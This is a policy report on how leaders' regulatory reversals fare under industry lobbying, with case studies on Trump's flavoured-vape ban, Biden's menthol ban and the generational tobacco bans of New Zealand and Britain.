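# How long political leaders' changes of position on technology regulation last under industry lobbying

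## What it means for a leader's change of position to last

Presidents and prime ministers sometimes change their minds about how to regulate a technology or a product. The companies and groups that stand to lose then press the government to change back. Some new positions last for decades and others for a few months, and the size of the opposing industry only partly explains the difference.

A recent British case shows how easily a leader's change of position can be undone. In September 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a nationwide digital identity scheme meant to curb illegal migration. Ten months later, Starmer was about to be succeeded by Andy Burnham, also of the Labour Party. Burnham's spokesperson told reporters on a Saturday that the scheme would not go ahead, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). By the following Tuesday the new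 government had abolished sales tax on household electricity, worth about £45 a year to a household, and was funding the cut with money from the cancelled scheme, according to IBTimes UK's *Day One Promise Delivered* (2026).

From here on, a "change of position" means a leader's public move from one stance on a regulation to a clearly different one, towards either stricter or looser rules. A reversal happens when the same leader or a successor abandons the new position. Counter-lobbying is organised pressure on a government to undo or weaken a position it has just taken. Manufacturers and their trade associations do most of it in the cases that follow, but the term also covers health charities and civil liberties groups that fight a new policy.

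### Three tests and four outcomes

"Lasting" can mean several things, so each case is judged on whether the change survives the leader's own term, whether it survives a change of leader or party, and whether anyone applies it in practice.

Starmer's identity scheme passed the first test, if only because his term ended so soon, but failed the second even though the same party stayed in power. British policies face the second test often, because the country changes leaders often. Burnham is its seventh in ten years, according to ABC News' *Andy Burnham to become UK's next prime minister* (2026).

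The test of practice is easy to overlook because a law that nobody applies can look like one that lasted. In Britain, Parliament passes an Act, but ministers often decide when its sections take effect. The Care Act 2014 provided for a lifetime cap on what a person pays for social care. Successive governments delayed the cap, redesigned it and finally abandoned it. The section remains on the statute book but has never come into force. The Hansard Society's *Legislation Watch* (2026) gives this example and cites a House of Lords Library estimate that 480 Acts passed between 1960 and 2020 contain at least one provision that never came fully into force. A government can also decline to apply a law that is in force, which is called non-enforcement.

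The tests have four possible outcomes. A change of position has held if it has passed every test it has faced so far. It is weakened if it survives but exemptions, delays or lax enforcement remove much of its effect. It is reversed if a government abandons it, and revived if a later government takes it up again. Some policies are revived and then reversed again. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton undid the order in February 1993, George W. Bush brought the policy back in February 2001, and Barack Obama undid it again in January 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) uses this sequence to show why policies made by executive order may be less likely to persist.

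### The instruments, from a statement to a treaty

A commitment can take several forms, or instruments, such as an executive order. These instruments differ in who can undo them, by what steps and how fast.

A statement, such as a speech, a manifesto line or a press release, is the weakest form a change of position can take. It binds nobody, and the leader or a successor can quickly withdraw it with another statement. The deterrent is embarrassment, which a successor may not feel.

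In a voluntary agreement, companies promise a government that they will do something no law requires. Either side can withdraw immediately. A company can also stop complying without announcing it, and the government may learn of this late unless someone is checking.

An executive order is a US president's written direction to federal agencies. It has the force of law, but only within limits. For instance, a president cannot use one to spend money that Congress has not provided. A later president can revoke it without anyone else's approval, even on the first day in office, as Joe Biden did with several of Donald Trump's orders in January 2021. An order that stays in force may still not achieve its aim. Barack Obama ordered steps towards closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility in the first week of his presidency, and it was still open when the Congressional Research Service wrote about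 the order in 2024.

Agency rules take longer to remove. Congress can give a federal agency the power to issue rules that bind companies as a statute would. Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, explain that an agency must generally follow the same procedure to rescind such a rule as to make one. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The process typically takes around a year, according to Brookings' *What will deregulation look like under the second Trump administration*. Opponents can then sue, and the agency has to give the court good reasons for the new policy, address any factual findings that supported the old one, and consider the interests of people who had relied on it. Courts have generally treated postponing a published rule as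 amending it, so a delay generally requires the same procedure. Guidance, in which an agency explains how it reads or means to apply the law, is much easier to remove. A new administration can usually withdraw it without asking for comments, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* explains.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 also gives Congress a faster way to cancel a recent rule, by a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* (2025) notes that the cancellation takes effect immediately. Congress has 60 legislative days to act, and the window reopens for a new Congress if the agency submitted the rule too near the end of the old one, so a rule finished in a president's last months is especially vulnerable to cancellation. The agency may not afterwards issue a rule in "substantially the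 same form". Congress had used the Act once before 2017. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) counts 16 uses in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. Some of the 2025 targets were decisions that the government's own auditors did not consider rules. The scope of the ban on similar rules is unsettled. In August 2025 a federal appeals court let a narrow rule on data breaches stand although Congress had cancelled a much broader rule containing similar provisions.

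Repealing an American statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so repeal can mean waiting years for one party to control both houses and the presidency. A British government with a solid majority in the House of Commons can repeal an Act much more easily, often within a year or so. It may not even need to, because it can control when the Act's provisions take effect. For example, the Sentencing Act 2026 allowed earlier release for many prisoners, and on 8 June a minister signed an order to start the scheme on 2 September, but in July Burnham announced a pause. The courts ruled in 1995 that ministers may not lawfully decide never to bring a provision into force, but, as the Hansard Society points out, no court can compel them to bring one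 into force.

In the United States, leaving a treaty may be easier than repealing a statute, even though treaties look more solid and joining one may be harder than passing a statute. The president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to join a treaty, but the Constitution does not mention leaving, and over the twentieth century presidents came to do that alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). In 2023 Congress forbade a president to leave NATO's founding treaty without its approval, the first time it had done so for a particular treaty. The Justice Department had already taken the view in 2020 that Congress has no power to restrict withdrawal, and courts have so far avoided deciding the question. The treaty's own notice period is usually what slows an exit. The United States gave notice on 27 February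 2026 that it was leaving the 1992 climate convention, and the United Nations' official notification, *United States of America* (2026), puts the date of exit exactly one year later. Whether a later president could rejoin without a new Senate vote is also an open question, as Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) observes.

### Credible commitment

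The standard argument for a government making its own promises hard to break is that the best promise to make may not be the best one to keep. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed this in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, and the problem is now known as time inconsistency.

Their example is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, it is best to protect them with expensive dams and levees. The government announces that it will never build dams or levees there. People would stay away if they believed this, but they can work out that once enough of them have moved in, building will be the government's best choice. So they move in, and the government builds. It reverses its position even though nobody is short-sighted and its goal never changes.

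In the two-period version of the argument, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public chooses actions x₁ and x₂, and society's welfare is S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂). The public looks ahead, so its first action depends on both policies: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). Its second depends on everything before it: x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that waits for the second period and then does its best takes x₁ as given, and chooses π₂ so that

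(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government able to bind itself beforehand would add one more term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This term is the effect of the expected policy on what people do in advance, multiplied by the value of that effect to society. Unless the term is zero, the two governments choose different policies, and the one that remains free to change its policy does worse.

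Regulation works the same way. Suppose a government bans an ingredient starting in five years. Manufacturers who expect the ban to start on time will redesign their products, while those who doubt it will wait. If most of them wait, there will be no substitute on the shelves when the date arrives, and the government will have a good reason to postpone the ban, so their doubt makes the delay they expected more likely.

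The solution is a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would be difficult or damaging to whoever made it. *Rules vs. Discretion*, from the St. Louis Fed, explains that a law against building on the flood plain would make the promise easy to keep, because there would be no houses to protect. Two cautions apply when using this idea in politics. First, Kydland and Prescott assume a shared, fixed goal, but a new president often wants something different from the last one and may reverse a policy for that reason alone. Second, commitments can make bad rules as hard to reverse as good ones.

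A policy can also become harder to undo simply by operating. Once in force, it creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. Firms that have paid to comply may not want to see rivals excused. People who receive a benefit will defend it, and officials whose jobs depend on a programme know how to make the case for it. Feedback can also weaken a policy when the costs are plain to a few and the benefits are thinly spread. It also takes time to develop. The British cap on care costs had never paid anyone when ministers dropped it, so there were no recipients to object.

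### Why lobbying goes on after the decision

It usually makes financial sense for an industry to keep lobbying after it has lost. If a rule will cost an industry $500 million a year, a campaign with a 10% chance of delaying it by one year is worth up to $50 million to the industry (0.10 × $500 million), and a campaign with a 1% chance is worth up to $5 million. These are upper limits, since a delay may only postpone some of the costs, and each firm would rather its competitors paid for the campaign. Stakes of this size are realistic. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated the average value of an American energy policy to a lobbying group at over $500 million.

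The decision also gives lobbyists new opportunities to influence policy, because the government still has to write the detailed rules, set the starting date, grant exemptions and fund inspectors. Most of this happens with fewer reporters watching. *Three Essays on Lobbying* (You, 2014) found that almost half of the American lobbying on specific bills between 1998 and 2012 took place after Congress had passed them. An industry that fails can also try again the next year, so the rule survives only if its defenders win every time. If a rule has a 10% chance of repeal each year, independent of other years, it has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

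### What caused a reversal

This evidence doesn't prove that lobbying caused any particular reversal, because leaders also retreat for other reasons, such as an approaching election, a recent election loss, a court ruling, new evidence, or a policy that didn't work. The identity scheme's outcome can be explained without an industry campaign. The scheme met strong opposition in a country that has long resisted identity cards, the prime minister who proposed it was one of the least popular in decades, and the successor wanted to spend the money on something else.

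A reversal that follows a lobbying campaign was not necessarily caused by it. Groups choose their fights and may spend most where a government is already wavering, so the reversal might have happened anyway. Kang names this kind of selection as one of the main statistical obstacles to measuring the effect of lobbying. There are usually lobbyists on the other side too, and their efforts cancel part of the effect. Influence can also leave no trace, as when a minister anticipates the likely reaction and quietly drops a clause.

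A reversal after lobbying can sometimes serve the public. Among the theories You reviews, one describes lobbying as an exchange of favours for votes, and another describes it as a transfer of information. Companies know things about their products that officials do not, and they are sometimes right that a rule will fail, so a government that changes course in response may be correcting a mistake. The evidence for which of these happened is mostly circumstantial. It includes internal documents, the dates of meetings, a leader's sudden use of an argument that the industry had been making for months, and the behaviour of other governments under similar pressure.

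### How the cases were chosen

Eight cases follow, several of them pairs. They cover vapes and menthol cigarettes; a ban on tobacco sales by year of birth; ozone-destroying chemicals and a weedkiller; encryption; cryptocurrency; social media; and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), with separate cases for Britain and the United States. Each has a leader or government with a datable public position, an organised interest with a stake in it, and a record of what happened next. The cases were also chosen for variety in policy instruments and results.

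The cases in this report are not a random sample, so the share that ended in reversal is not a reliable estimate of how often leaders reverse. Reporters are more likely to cover a dramatic retreat than a rule that stays in force for twenty years. The cases also leave out leaders who foresaw a fight and never announced a change, though lobbying may succeed most with them. Most of the cases come from wealthy democracies, especially the United States and Britain. They also vary in age, from the 1987 ozone treaty, which has outlasted many governments, to the commitments on frontier AI, which are a few years old at most and have had far less time to fail.

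## Flavoured vapes and menthol cigarettes: two American presidents retreat

Donald Trump backed a ban on most flavoured e-cigarettes, and Joe Biden backed one on menthol cigarettes. Each president gave up his ban ahead of an election. Neither needed a vote in Congress, because a 2009 statute had given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco products.

That statute requires a company to get the FDA's authorisation before it sells a new tobacco product. In 2017, Trump's first year in office, the agency issued guidance that let e-cigarettes stay on the market without authorisation. A judge later ruled that the FDA had exceeded its authority, according to *Holding FDA Accountable for Regulation of New Tobacco Products* (2026) by ACS CAN, the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm and one of the groups that sued. By 2019, e-cigarettes were on sale illegally and the government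 was choosing not to act. To ban the flavoured ones, the FDA only had to announce that it would start enforcing the law.

### Eight weeks in 2019

On 11 September 2019 Trump announced in the Oval Office that his administration would ban all flavoured vapes except tobacco-flavoured ones. "We can't allow people to get sick," he said, and his health secretary, Alex Azar, promised to "clear the market", according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Announces Ban On Flavored E-Cigarettes*. Makers could bring the banned flavours back if they won authorisation.

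Officials were alarmed that the share of high school students who vaped had risen from 11.7% in 2017 to 27.5% in 2019, and that an unexplained lung disease was killing people who vaped. Investigators later traced the disease mainly to an additive in illicit cannabis vapes, leaving teenage use as the main reason for a ban.

Two days after the announcement, Trump softened his tone on Twitter, praising vaping as a substitute for smoking while still saying young children should be kept away from it. Aides took this as the first sign that he might back out, according to *Why Trump pulled back from ban on e-cigarette flavors*, an account by Washington Post reporters published in The Day.

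The counter-lobbying had begun by then. KFF Health News' *‘We Vape, We Vote’* describes how vapers filled Twitter, the White House comment line and the steps of state legislatures with that slogan. The Vapor Technology Association, a trade group for manufacturers and vape shops, made a television advertisement in which vapers appealed directly to Trump, and announced that it would air mainly on Fox News in Washington (Vapor Technology Association, 2019). Trump's campaign manager, Brad Parscale, privately warned him that the ban could hurt him in battleground states, and in late October shared internal polling to support the point.

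By 31 October officials had decided to exempt menthol vapes from the plan, partly because new data showed that few young people used them. On 4 November the White House budget office cleared the policy, and officials scheduled a news conference for the next morning. That evening, on a flight to a rally in Kentucky, Trump refused to sign the one-page memo, abandoning his new position after 54 days. An adviser told the Post that Trump feared job losses, and White House and campaign officials said he was also worried about his re-election.

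These accounts come from anonymous officials, but they agree with one another. *Trump is backing off banning flavored e-cigarettes* (Lemire and Superville, 2019) cites two White House and campaign officials who said the same. Trump's commitment also seems to have been weak. One senior official told the Post that Trump knew little about the issue and "was just doing it for Melania and Ivanka", his wife and daughter.

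### The poll of vapers

The industry's most widely cited evidence was a poll by McLaughlin & Associates, a firm that had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign. The Vapor Technology Association paid for it, and Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative group that opposed the ban, publicised the results. McLaughlin questioned 4,669 vapers in 17 battleground states between 17 and 22 October, according to Reason's *Does the Pending Federal Ban on Flavored E-Cigarettes Endanger Trump's Re-Election?* Of these, 83% said they were likely to decide their vote solely on a candidate's position on vaping, and 74% said a flavour ban would make them less likely to vote for Trump.

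The 74% figure overstates the danger to Trump. About 51% of the sample approved of his performance, and 65% of that group said a ban would make them less likely to vote for him, which is about 33% of the sample (0.51 × 0.65). More than half of the 74% were therefore people who did not approve of Trump, many of whom may never have intended to vote for him. People who want to stop a policy also have a reason to exaggerate how they would react to it.

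The poll sampled only vapers, so it could not show how a ban would affect the election overall. It left out other voters, such as parents who might have rewarded Trump for a ban. The respondents may not have been typical vapers either, since 94% said vaping had got them off cigarettes.

Polls of the wider public, by contrast, found majority support for a ban. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Poll* (2019), commissioned by that health group, found that likely voters backed the plan by 73% to 22%, with 74% of Republicans in favour. KFF's *Data Note* (2019), from a health research organisation with no stake in the ban, found a much narrower margin among all adults, 52% to 44%. Part of the gap may come from age, because 63% of adults under 30 opposed a ban and young adults vote less. Neither poll could settle the industry's main point, which was about how strongly people felt. A vaper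 who has lost a favourite product may be more likely to remember the ban on election day than a parent who mildly favours it.

Lobbyists applied this reasoning to Florida, which Trump had won by 113,000 votes in 2016 and which had about 873,000 adult vapers. They argued that he could lose the state if one in eight vapers turned against him. That is about 109,000 people, which would roughly erase his margin if they all stayed at home. Half as many would be enough if they switched to the Democrat. But Axios' *GOP allies warn vaping ban will sink Trump in 2020* (2019) pointed out that the argument assumed, without evidence, that vapers had voted for Trump, that they would stop vaping without flavours, that they voted on this issue alone and that the Democratic candidate would be friendlier to vaping.

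Past elections offered little proof that vapers voted as a bloc. Vaping activists took credit for Senator Ron Johnson's unexpected win in Wisconsin in 2016, and Johnson thanked them for it. His opponent's campaign manager told KFF Health News that he had seen no money or data to support the claim. This uncertainty didn't help the ban, because Trump had to decide a year before the election, and doing nothing was the safest way to avoid losing vapers' votes.

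### Jobs, smokers and smuggling

Opponents also objected to the policy itself. In WHYY's *Politics, industry backlash, stall White House ban on flavored vaping products*, Paul Blair of Americans for Tax Reform said the industry supported 150,000 jobs. Most adult vapers preferred flavours other than tobacco, and opponents argued that a ban would send some of them back to cigarettes, which are far more dangerous. They also compared the plan to alcohol prohibition in the 1920s.

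Health groups replied that flavours drew teenagers to vaping. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids cited survey data in which 97% of young people who vaped had used a flavoured product in the past month and 70% gave flavours as their reason for vaping. The American Lung Association added that the fight involved big tobacco companies as well as small shops, because Altria and Reynolds were major players in e-cigarettes.

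Later events gave each side some support. Illegal flavoured vapes flooded the market, as the ban's opponents had warned, although the 2019 ban never took effect and so cannot have caused this. By some estimates, Chinese disposable devices now account for 80% of American sales. Teenage vaping has fallen to its lowest level in more than ten years, even though flavours are easy to find. Perrone (2026), in *FDA move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches into U.S. blindsides officials*, links the fall to the pandemic and to new state and federal restrictions.

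### What survived in January 2020

Trump brought both sides to the White House on 22 November 2019, and on 2 January 2020 the FDA issued a narrower policy. Companies had 30 days to stop selling flavoured cartridges, the small pods that had made Juul popular in schools, or risk enforcement. The policy covered fruit and mint but not menthol or tobacco flavours. It also exempted disposable vapes and flavoured liquids for refillable devices, the main business of vape shops, unless the seller targeted minors or failed to prevent their access. The FDA expected "minimal impact" on small manufacturers such as vape shops, according to Consultant360. Congress had separately raised the minimum age for buying tobacco products from 18 to 21, which Juul and much of the industry supported.

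The exemptions closely matched the groups that had complained loudest. The policy was also weak in form. Glantz (2020), in *FDA announces enforcement plan for some flavored e-cigs*, stressed that it was only a non-binding statement of how the FDA planned to enforce the law, not a law or regulation itself. Juul had already withdrawn most of its flavours, and disposable vapes soon replaced them.

Even this compromise left Trump unhappy. Two weeks later he told Azar on speakerphone that he should never have got involved in vaping, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2020).

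### "Saving" vaping, 2024 to 2026

In the 2024 campaign Trump promised to "save" vaping. Reynolds and Altria gave millions of dollars to political committees supporting him and to other administration priorities, including his inauguration and his planned White House ballroom. The promise made no progress for more than a year because Trump's own FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, distrusted flavoured vapes. In February 2026 one of Makary's deputies blocked the approval of mango and blueberry products from the company Glas, although FDA reviewers had been ready to authorise them.

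Vaping executives complained to Trump, and the White House saw the industry as one of several groups that mattered for the November 2026 elections, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump FDA chief is leaving after angering pharma CEOs, vaping lobbyists* (2026). Within a week in May the policy changed:

- On 5 May the FDA authorised the Glas products, the first in any flavour other than tobacco or menthol. Users must verify their age with a government ID and keep the device paired with a phone, and FDA (2026) cited this technology as the main safeguard against teenage use.
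- On 8 May it replaced the 2020 policy with guidance that gives low priority to enforcement against many unauthorised vapes and nicotine pouches while it reviews their applications.
- On 12 May Makary resigned. He left because he opposed approving fruit-flavoured vapes, four people told Jewett (2026), in *F.D.A. Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns After Weeks of Pressure*, though drug companies and anti-abortion groups had also been campaigning against him.

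The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had pressed Makary to approve the products, according to CBS News' *Marty Makary resigns as FDA commissioner after internal tensions*. The scientific case for approval was weaker than the case for earlier products. In a memo released in June, the FDA acknowledged no statistically significant difference between smokers who used the Glas fruit flavours and those who used tobacco-flavoured vapes, as Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*. Makers of menthol vapes had previously had to show such a difference, but the agency said Glas did not need to because the age lock would keep young people from using its vapes.

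Predictions about the new guidance's effects differ. ACS CAN expects it to let thousands of products enter or stay on the market. But The National Law Review's *FDA’s New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance* (2026) explains that a product qualifies only after its application has passed two preliminary reviews, and that an application for a flavoured product must also contain enough data for the FDA to judge the product's effect on public health. Brian King, a former FDA tobacco director who now works for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, told Perrone that few applications get that far and that the large tobacco companies will benefit most. The trade group for smaller firms has the same worry.

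Trump's new position now faces counter-lobbying. In July 2026 health groups sued to overturn the guidance, partly because the FDA had issued it without asking for public comments. The maker of the Naked 100 brand has asked to join the case to defend the guidance, according to Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*. The argument about public comments has already worked for the vape industry. In August a federal appeals court overturned FDA decisions blocking more than 1.2 million flavoured products (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). The court held that the repeated refusals amounted to a rule, which the agency should have opened to comment.

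### Biden's menthol ban

The 2009 statute banned fruit, candy and most other flavours in cigarettes but exempted menthol, which cools the throat and makes smoke easier to inhale. Nearly 85% of Black smokers use menthol cigarettes, compared with about 30% of white smokers. In 2018 Trump's first FDA commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, announced plans to ban menthol cigarettes, but the plans lapsed after he left.

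Biden's FDA took up the idea of banning menthol cigarettes in April 2021, when it faced a lawsuit from health groups, and published a proposed rule a year later. The agency cited modelling in which a ban would prevent 324,000 to 654,000 deaths over 40 years. In October 2023 it sent the final version to the White House budget office, which met dozens of outside groups. The administration missed its target of March 2024, and in April the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, said the rule needed "significantly more time". Trump's administration withdrew the rule on 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration.

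Reynolds, which makes Newport, the leading menthol brand, lobbied against the ban, as did Altria and convenience stores. Civil rights groups split. The NAACP and the African American Tobacco Control Leadership Council supported it, arguing that companies had marketed menthols to Black Americans for decades and that the exemption left Black menthol smokers less protected than other smokers. The American Civil Liberties Union and Al Sharpton's National Action Network warned that an illicit market would give police another reason to stop Black people. They cited the case of Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after New York police tried to arrest him on suspicion of selling loose cigarettes.

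Some policing groups, including the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives, made the same argument. The FDA replied that it would act only against manufacturers, distributors and sellers, not individual smokers. This did not satisfy the critics, because the FDA does not control local police. Sharpton's group and the police executives' organisation had both taken tobacco money, which is a reason for caution about their motives. But the worry about policing was real, and groups without such funding shared it.

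News reports at the time attributed the delay to fear of losing Black voters in November 2024. The administration never said so, and there is less evidence about Biden's own reasoning than about Trump's.

### Why neither ban lasted

Both bans depended on an agency whose work the White House could stop, and both reached the budget office in the autumn before an election year. In each case the people most affected were a group the president's campaign was afraid to lose, while the expected benefits were spread across teenagers, future smokers and their families. Neither ban had taken effect, so no company had an investment in compliance to protect.

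Trump's enforcement policy could have started within weeks of his signature, whereas Biden's rule had to go through public comment. The three years between Biden's promise and the target date pushed the decision into the campaign. The delay also left the rule unfinished, so Trump's officials could simply withdraw it. If the FDA had published the ban in March 2024, it would have been too early for the next Congress to cancel it under the Congressional Review Act. Trump's officials would then have needed a new rulemaking to repeal the ban, although they could still have declined to enforce it.

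| Policy | Survived the leader's term? | Survived a change of leader? | Applied in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's 2019 flavour ban | No, dropped after 54 days | Not tested | No |
| The narrower policy of 2020 | Yes | Yes, under Biden, but Trump replaced it in 2026 | In part, as disposables took over |
| Biden's menthol ban | Only as an unfinished proposal | No, withdrawn within two days | No |
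| Trump's looser vaping policy of 2026 | Yes so far, with a lawsuit pending | Not yet tested | Just beginning |

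## The smoke-free generation: repealed in New Zealand, enacted in Britain

New Zealand and Britain each passed a law to stop shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. New Zealand's Parliament passed its version in December 2022 and repealed it 14 months later, before the ban had started. Britain's became law on 29 April 2026, and its sales ban starts on 1 January 2027.

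A ban of this kind replaces a minimum age with a date of birth, so someone born in December 2008 can buy cigarettes for life but someone born in January 2009 never can. Both countries already had a minimum age of 18, and the first people the ban covers turn 18 on 1 January 2027, so nobody loses a right they already have. The benefits come slowly. *New year, new smokefree future*, by the British anti-smoking charity ASH, cites a projection that smoking among people aged 14 to 30 will fall from 11.2% in 2023 to almost nothing by 2050.

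### New Zealand's Act and its repeal

Jacinda Ardern's Labour government was working towards a national goal that no more than 5% of people in any population group would smoke by 2025. Besides the generational ban, its 2022 Act set a very low limit on the nicotine in cigarettes, to make them less addictive, and required the number of shops selling tobacco to fall from about 6,000 to 600 by July 2024.

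Parliament passed the Act by 76 votes to 43, with the centre-right National Party and the libertarian ACT Party against. But National had taken the pro-regulation side on seven of ten tobacco and vaping laws since 2003, according to an analysis of party votes by University of Otago researchers for the Public Health Communication Centre. Its health spokesperson, Shane Reti, had supported the nicotine limit in committee. ACT had taken the pro-regulation side on two of nine occasions, and the populist New Zealand First on two of seven.

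Ardern resigned in January 2023, and Labour lost the election that October. National came first but needed two smaller parties to govern. Of the three, only New Zealand First had put repeal in its manifesto. It did not come up in the campaign, according to the Otago researchers. The parties agreed on repeal in their private coalition talks. Nicola Willis, National's incoming finance minister, said the two partners had been "insistent", as reported in The Examination's *New Zealand to drop world’s first ‘generational’ smoking ban* (2023).

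The new government passed the repeal in February 2024 under urgency, a procedure that skips committee hearings and public submissions. The vote at second reading was 68 to 54. Ministers did not wait for the outcome of a claim before the Waitangi Tribunal, which examines alleged breaches of the Crown's treaty with Māori.

### The coalition's reasons

Willis told the broadcaster TVNZ that the partners feared a big untaxed black market. They also expected that concentrating sales in 600 shops would lead to more robberies, including "ram raids", in which thieves drive a car into a shopfront. Willis added that repeal would protect tobacco tax revenue and so help pay for National's tax cuts. In the parliamentary debate, coalition MPs argued that the country was already on course for its 2025 goal.

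Hoek and Graham-DeMello, in *How did Government and Opposition MPs justify and oppose repealing the smokefree endgame measures?*, compare these arguments with the evidence. They point out that 17.1% of Māori adults smoked daily in 2023, more than three times the target. The New Zealand First MP they quote referred to the "headline" goal, which suggests the MP meant the national average, so the two sides were partly arguing about different numbers. But the official goal covered every group, so the MP was wrong by that measure.

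Hoek and Graham-DeMello cite research that the illicit tobacco trade had been stable and may have shrunk. But legal cigarettes still contained the usual amount of nicotine at the time, so the research could not show what smokers would do once legal cigarettes stopped satisfying them. No country had yet limited nicotine to that level.

The black market became a problem even without the law. Legal tobacco sales fell by more than 20% in 2025, and the associate health minister, Casey Costello, said black-market cigarettes were probably part of the reason. In *Legal tobacco sales fall*, a post on a New Zealand political blog, Farrar (2026) also doubted that smoking itself had dropped so far. The repealed measures cannot have caused the black market's growth, though they might have made it worse if they had been kept.

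The revenue argument is the most believable as a real motive, since a finance minister gains little by saying that a tax cut depends on people continuing to smoke. In *Thank you for smoking*, a blog post for the journal *Tobacco Control*, Canty and Hefler accused the government of choosing tax cuts over lives.

The arguments about lost tax revenue and robberies applied mainly to the nicotine limit and the cut in the number of shops selling tobacco. The coalition also repealed the generational ban, which would have cost the treasury almost nothing before 2027 and would not have stopped any shop from selling tobacco.

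### The shopkeepers' campaign

Tobacco companies were lobbying for repeal before the election. In August 2023, online advertisements invited New Zealanders to sign a petition against the Act on a website called Save Our Stores, which featured a corner-shop owner introduced as Bhavesh from Lower Hutt. Small print on the site said that British American Tobacco New Zealand and Imperial Brands "proudly supported" it. According to RNZ (2023), the country's public broadcaster, the privacy policy said that the companies provided the site.

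Ozarka and Hoek (2024) classed the campaign as astroturfing, a company campaign that looks like a grassroots one. Its Facebook advertisements claimed that the Act would increase burglaries and make gangs more powerful. Coalition politicians later made much the same arguments for repeal.

The companies' backing and the overlap in arguments are documented, but the claim that the companies persuaded the coalition is an inference. Hoek and Graham-DeMello support it by analysing the record of the repeal debate with a framework that lists the arguments tobacco companies typically use against regulation. They found strong parallels and few references to evidence. However, the arguments of a politician who sincerely worried about smuggling would match the framework just as well, and Hoek and Graham-DeMello leave open whether the borrowing was deliberate. Hoek had also argued publicly against the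 repeal.

New Zealand First would probably have wanted repeal even without the Save Our Stores campaign. It voted against tobacco tax rises in 2012 and 2016 and against plain packaging in 2016, years before the campaign existed. The tobacco companies may still have made repeal easier to defend by presenting it as protection for small shopkeepers.

### Britain's two bills

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, announced a generational ban at his party's conference in October 2023, reportedly inspired by New Zealand's. An independent review had recommended the idea to the government in 2022, but ministers had not adopted it. Sunak kept to his plan after November 2023, when New Zealand's coalition announced that it would repeal the country's ban and Malaysia's government removed a similar one from a bill after its attorney general called it unconstitutional.

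Sunak let Conservative MPs vote as they chose. In April 2024 the House of Commons backed the bill by 383 votes to 67, with Labour in favour. The 57 Conservatives who voted against included Kemi Badenoch, who became party leader that November. Sunak called an election for July before Parliament had passed the bill, so it lapsed.

Labour had promised the same ban in its manifesto and introduced a new bill in November 2024, as Full Fact's *Labour will ensure the next generation can never legally buy cigarettes* records. The bill took almost 18 months to pass. According to the UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026), it also bans vape advertising and creates powers to restrict packaging and to license tobacco shops.

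The industry's case resembled the one in New Zealand. Researchers at the University of Bath analysed submissions on Sunak's bill from tobacco and nicotine companies and their allies, and found that they used long-established arguments. The Bath group supported the legislation and gave evidence for it. Retailers also objected, and Forecourt Retailer's *Generational Smoking Ban spells chaos for small businesses and retailers* argued that enforcing the ban would burden small independent shops most.

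Forecourt Retailer also raised a legal objection. Northern Ireland still follows some European Union rules on goods, and opponents argued that a generational ban would conflict with them. Ireland, an EU member, had decided to raise its minimum age to 21 instead, to avoid such a conflict. The argument lost some force in August 2026, when Ireland's health department confirmed that it was considering a birth-date ban, according to The Irish Times' *New law could see young people barred from buying vapes and cigarettes* (2026).

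Governments have reason to take the threat of a lawsuit seriously. Balanga City in the Philippines banned tobacco sales to anyone born after 1 January 2000, but lost the ban in 2018 after the industry sued, according to *Interference with Endgame Policies* on Tobacco Tactics, a website run by the Bath researchers.

### What Burnham's government has started

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and appointed Yvette Cooper as health secretary, according to Xinhua's *British new PM Burnham forms new cabinet* (2026). Burnham had already dropped Starmer's digital identity scheme, but he kept the tobacco law.

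On 29 October ministers brought the first measures into force. Shops may no longer sell nicotine pouches or nicotine-free vapes to children, and companies may no longer give vapes away as a promotion. The Department of Health and Social Care announced the measures in *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026), where it also confirmed that the generational ban would start on 1 January and promised enforcement agencies up to £30 million a year until 2028/29. In November the government launched a national publicity campaign about the ban, according to Israel National News' *UK unveils 'smoke-free generation' campaign ahead of 2027 tobacco ban* (2026).

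The generational ban is in the Act itself, but several other parts need secondary rules, which ministers write under powers the Act gives them:

- **Age checks.** Regulations will set out which steps give a shop a defence if it sells to someone too young. In August, Parliament had yet to debate them, according to the department's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026). Shops can also defend themselves by showing that they took all reasonable steps.
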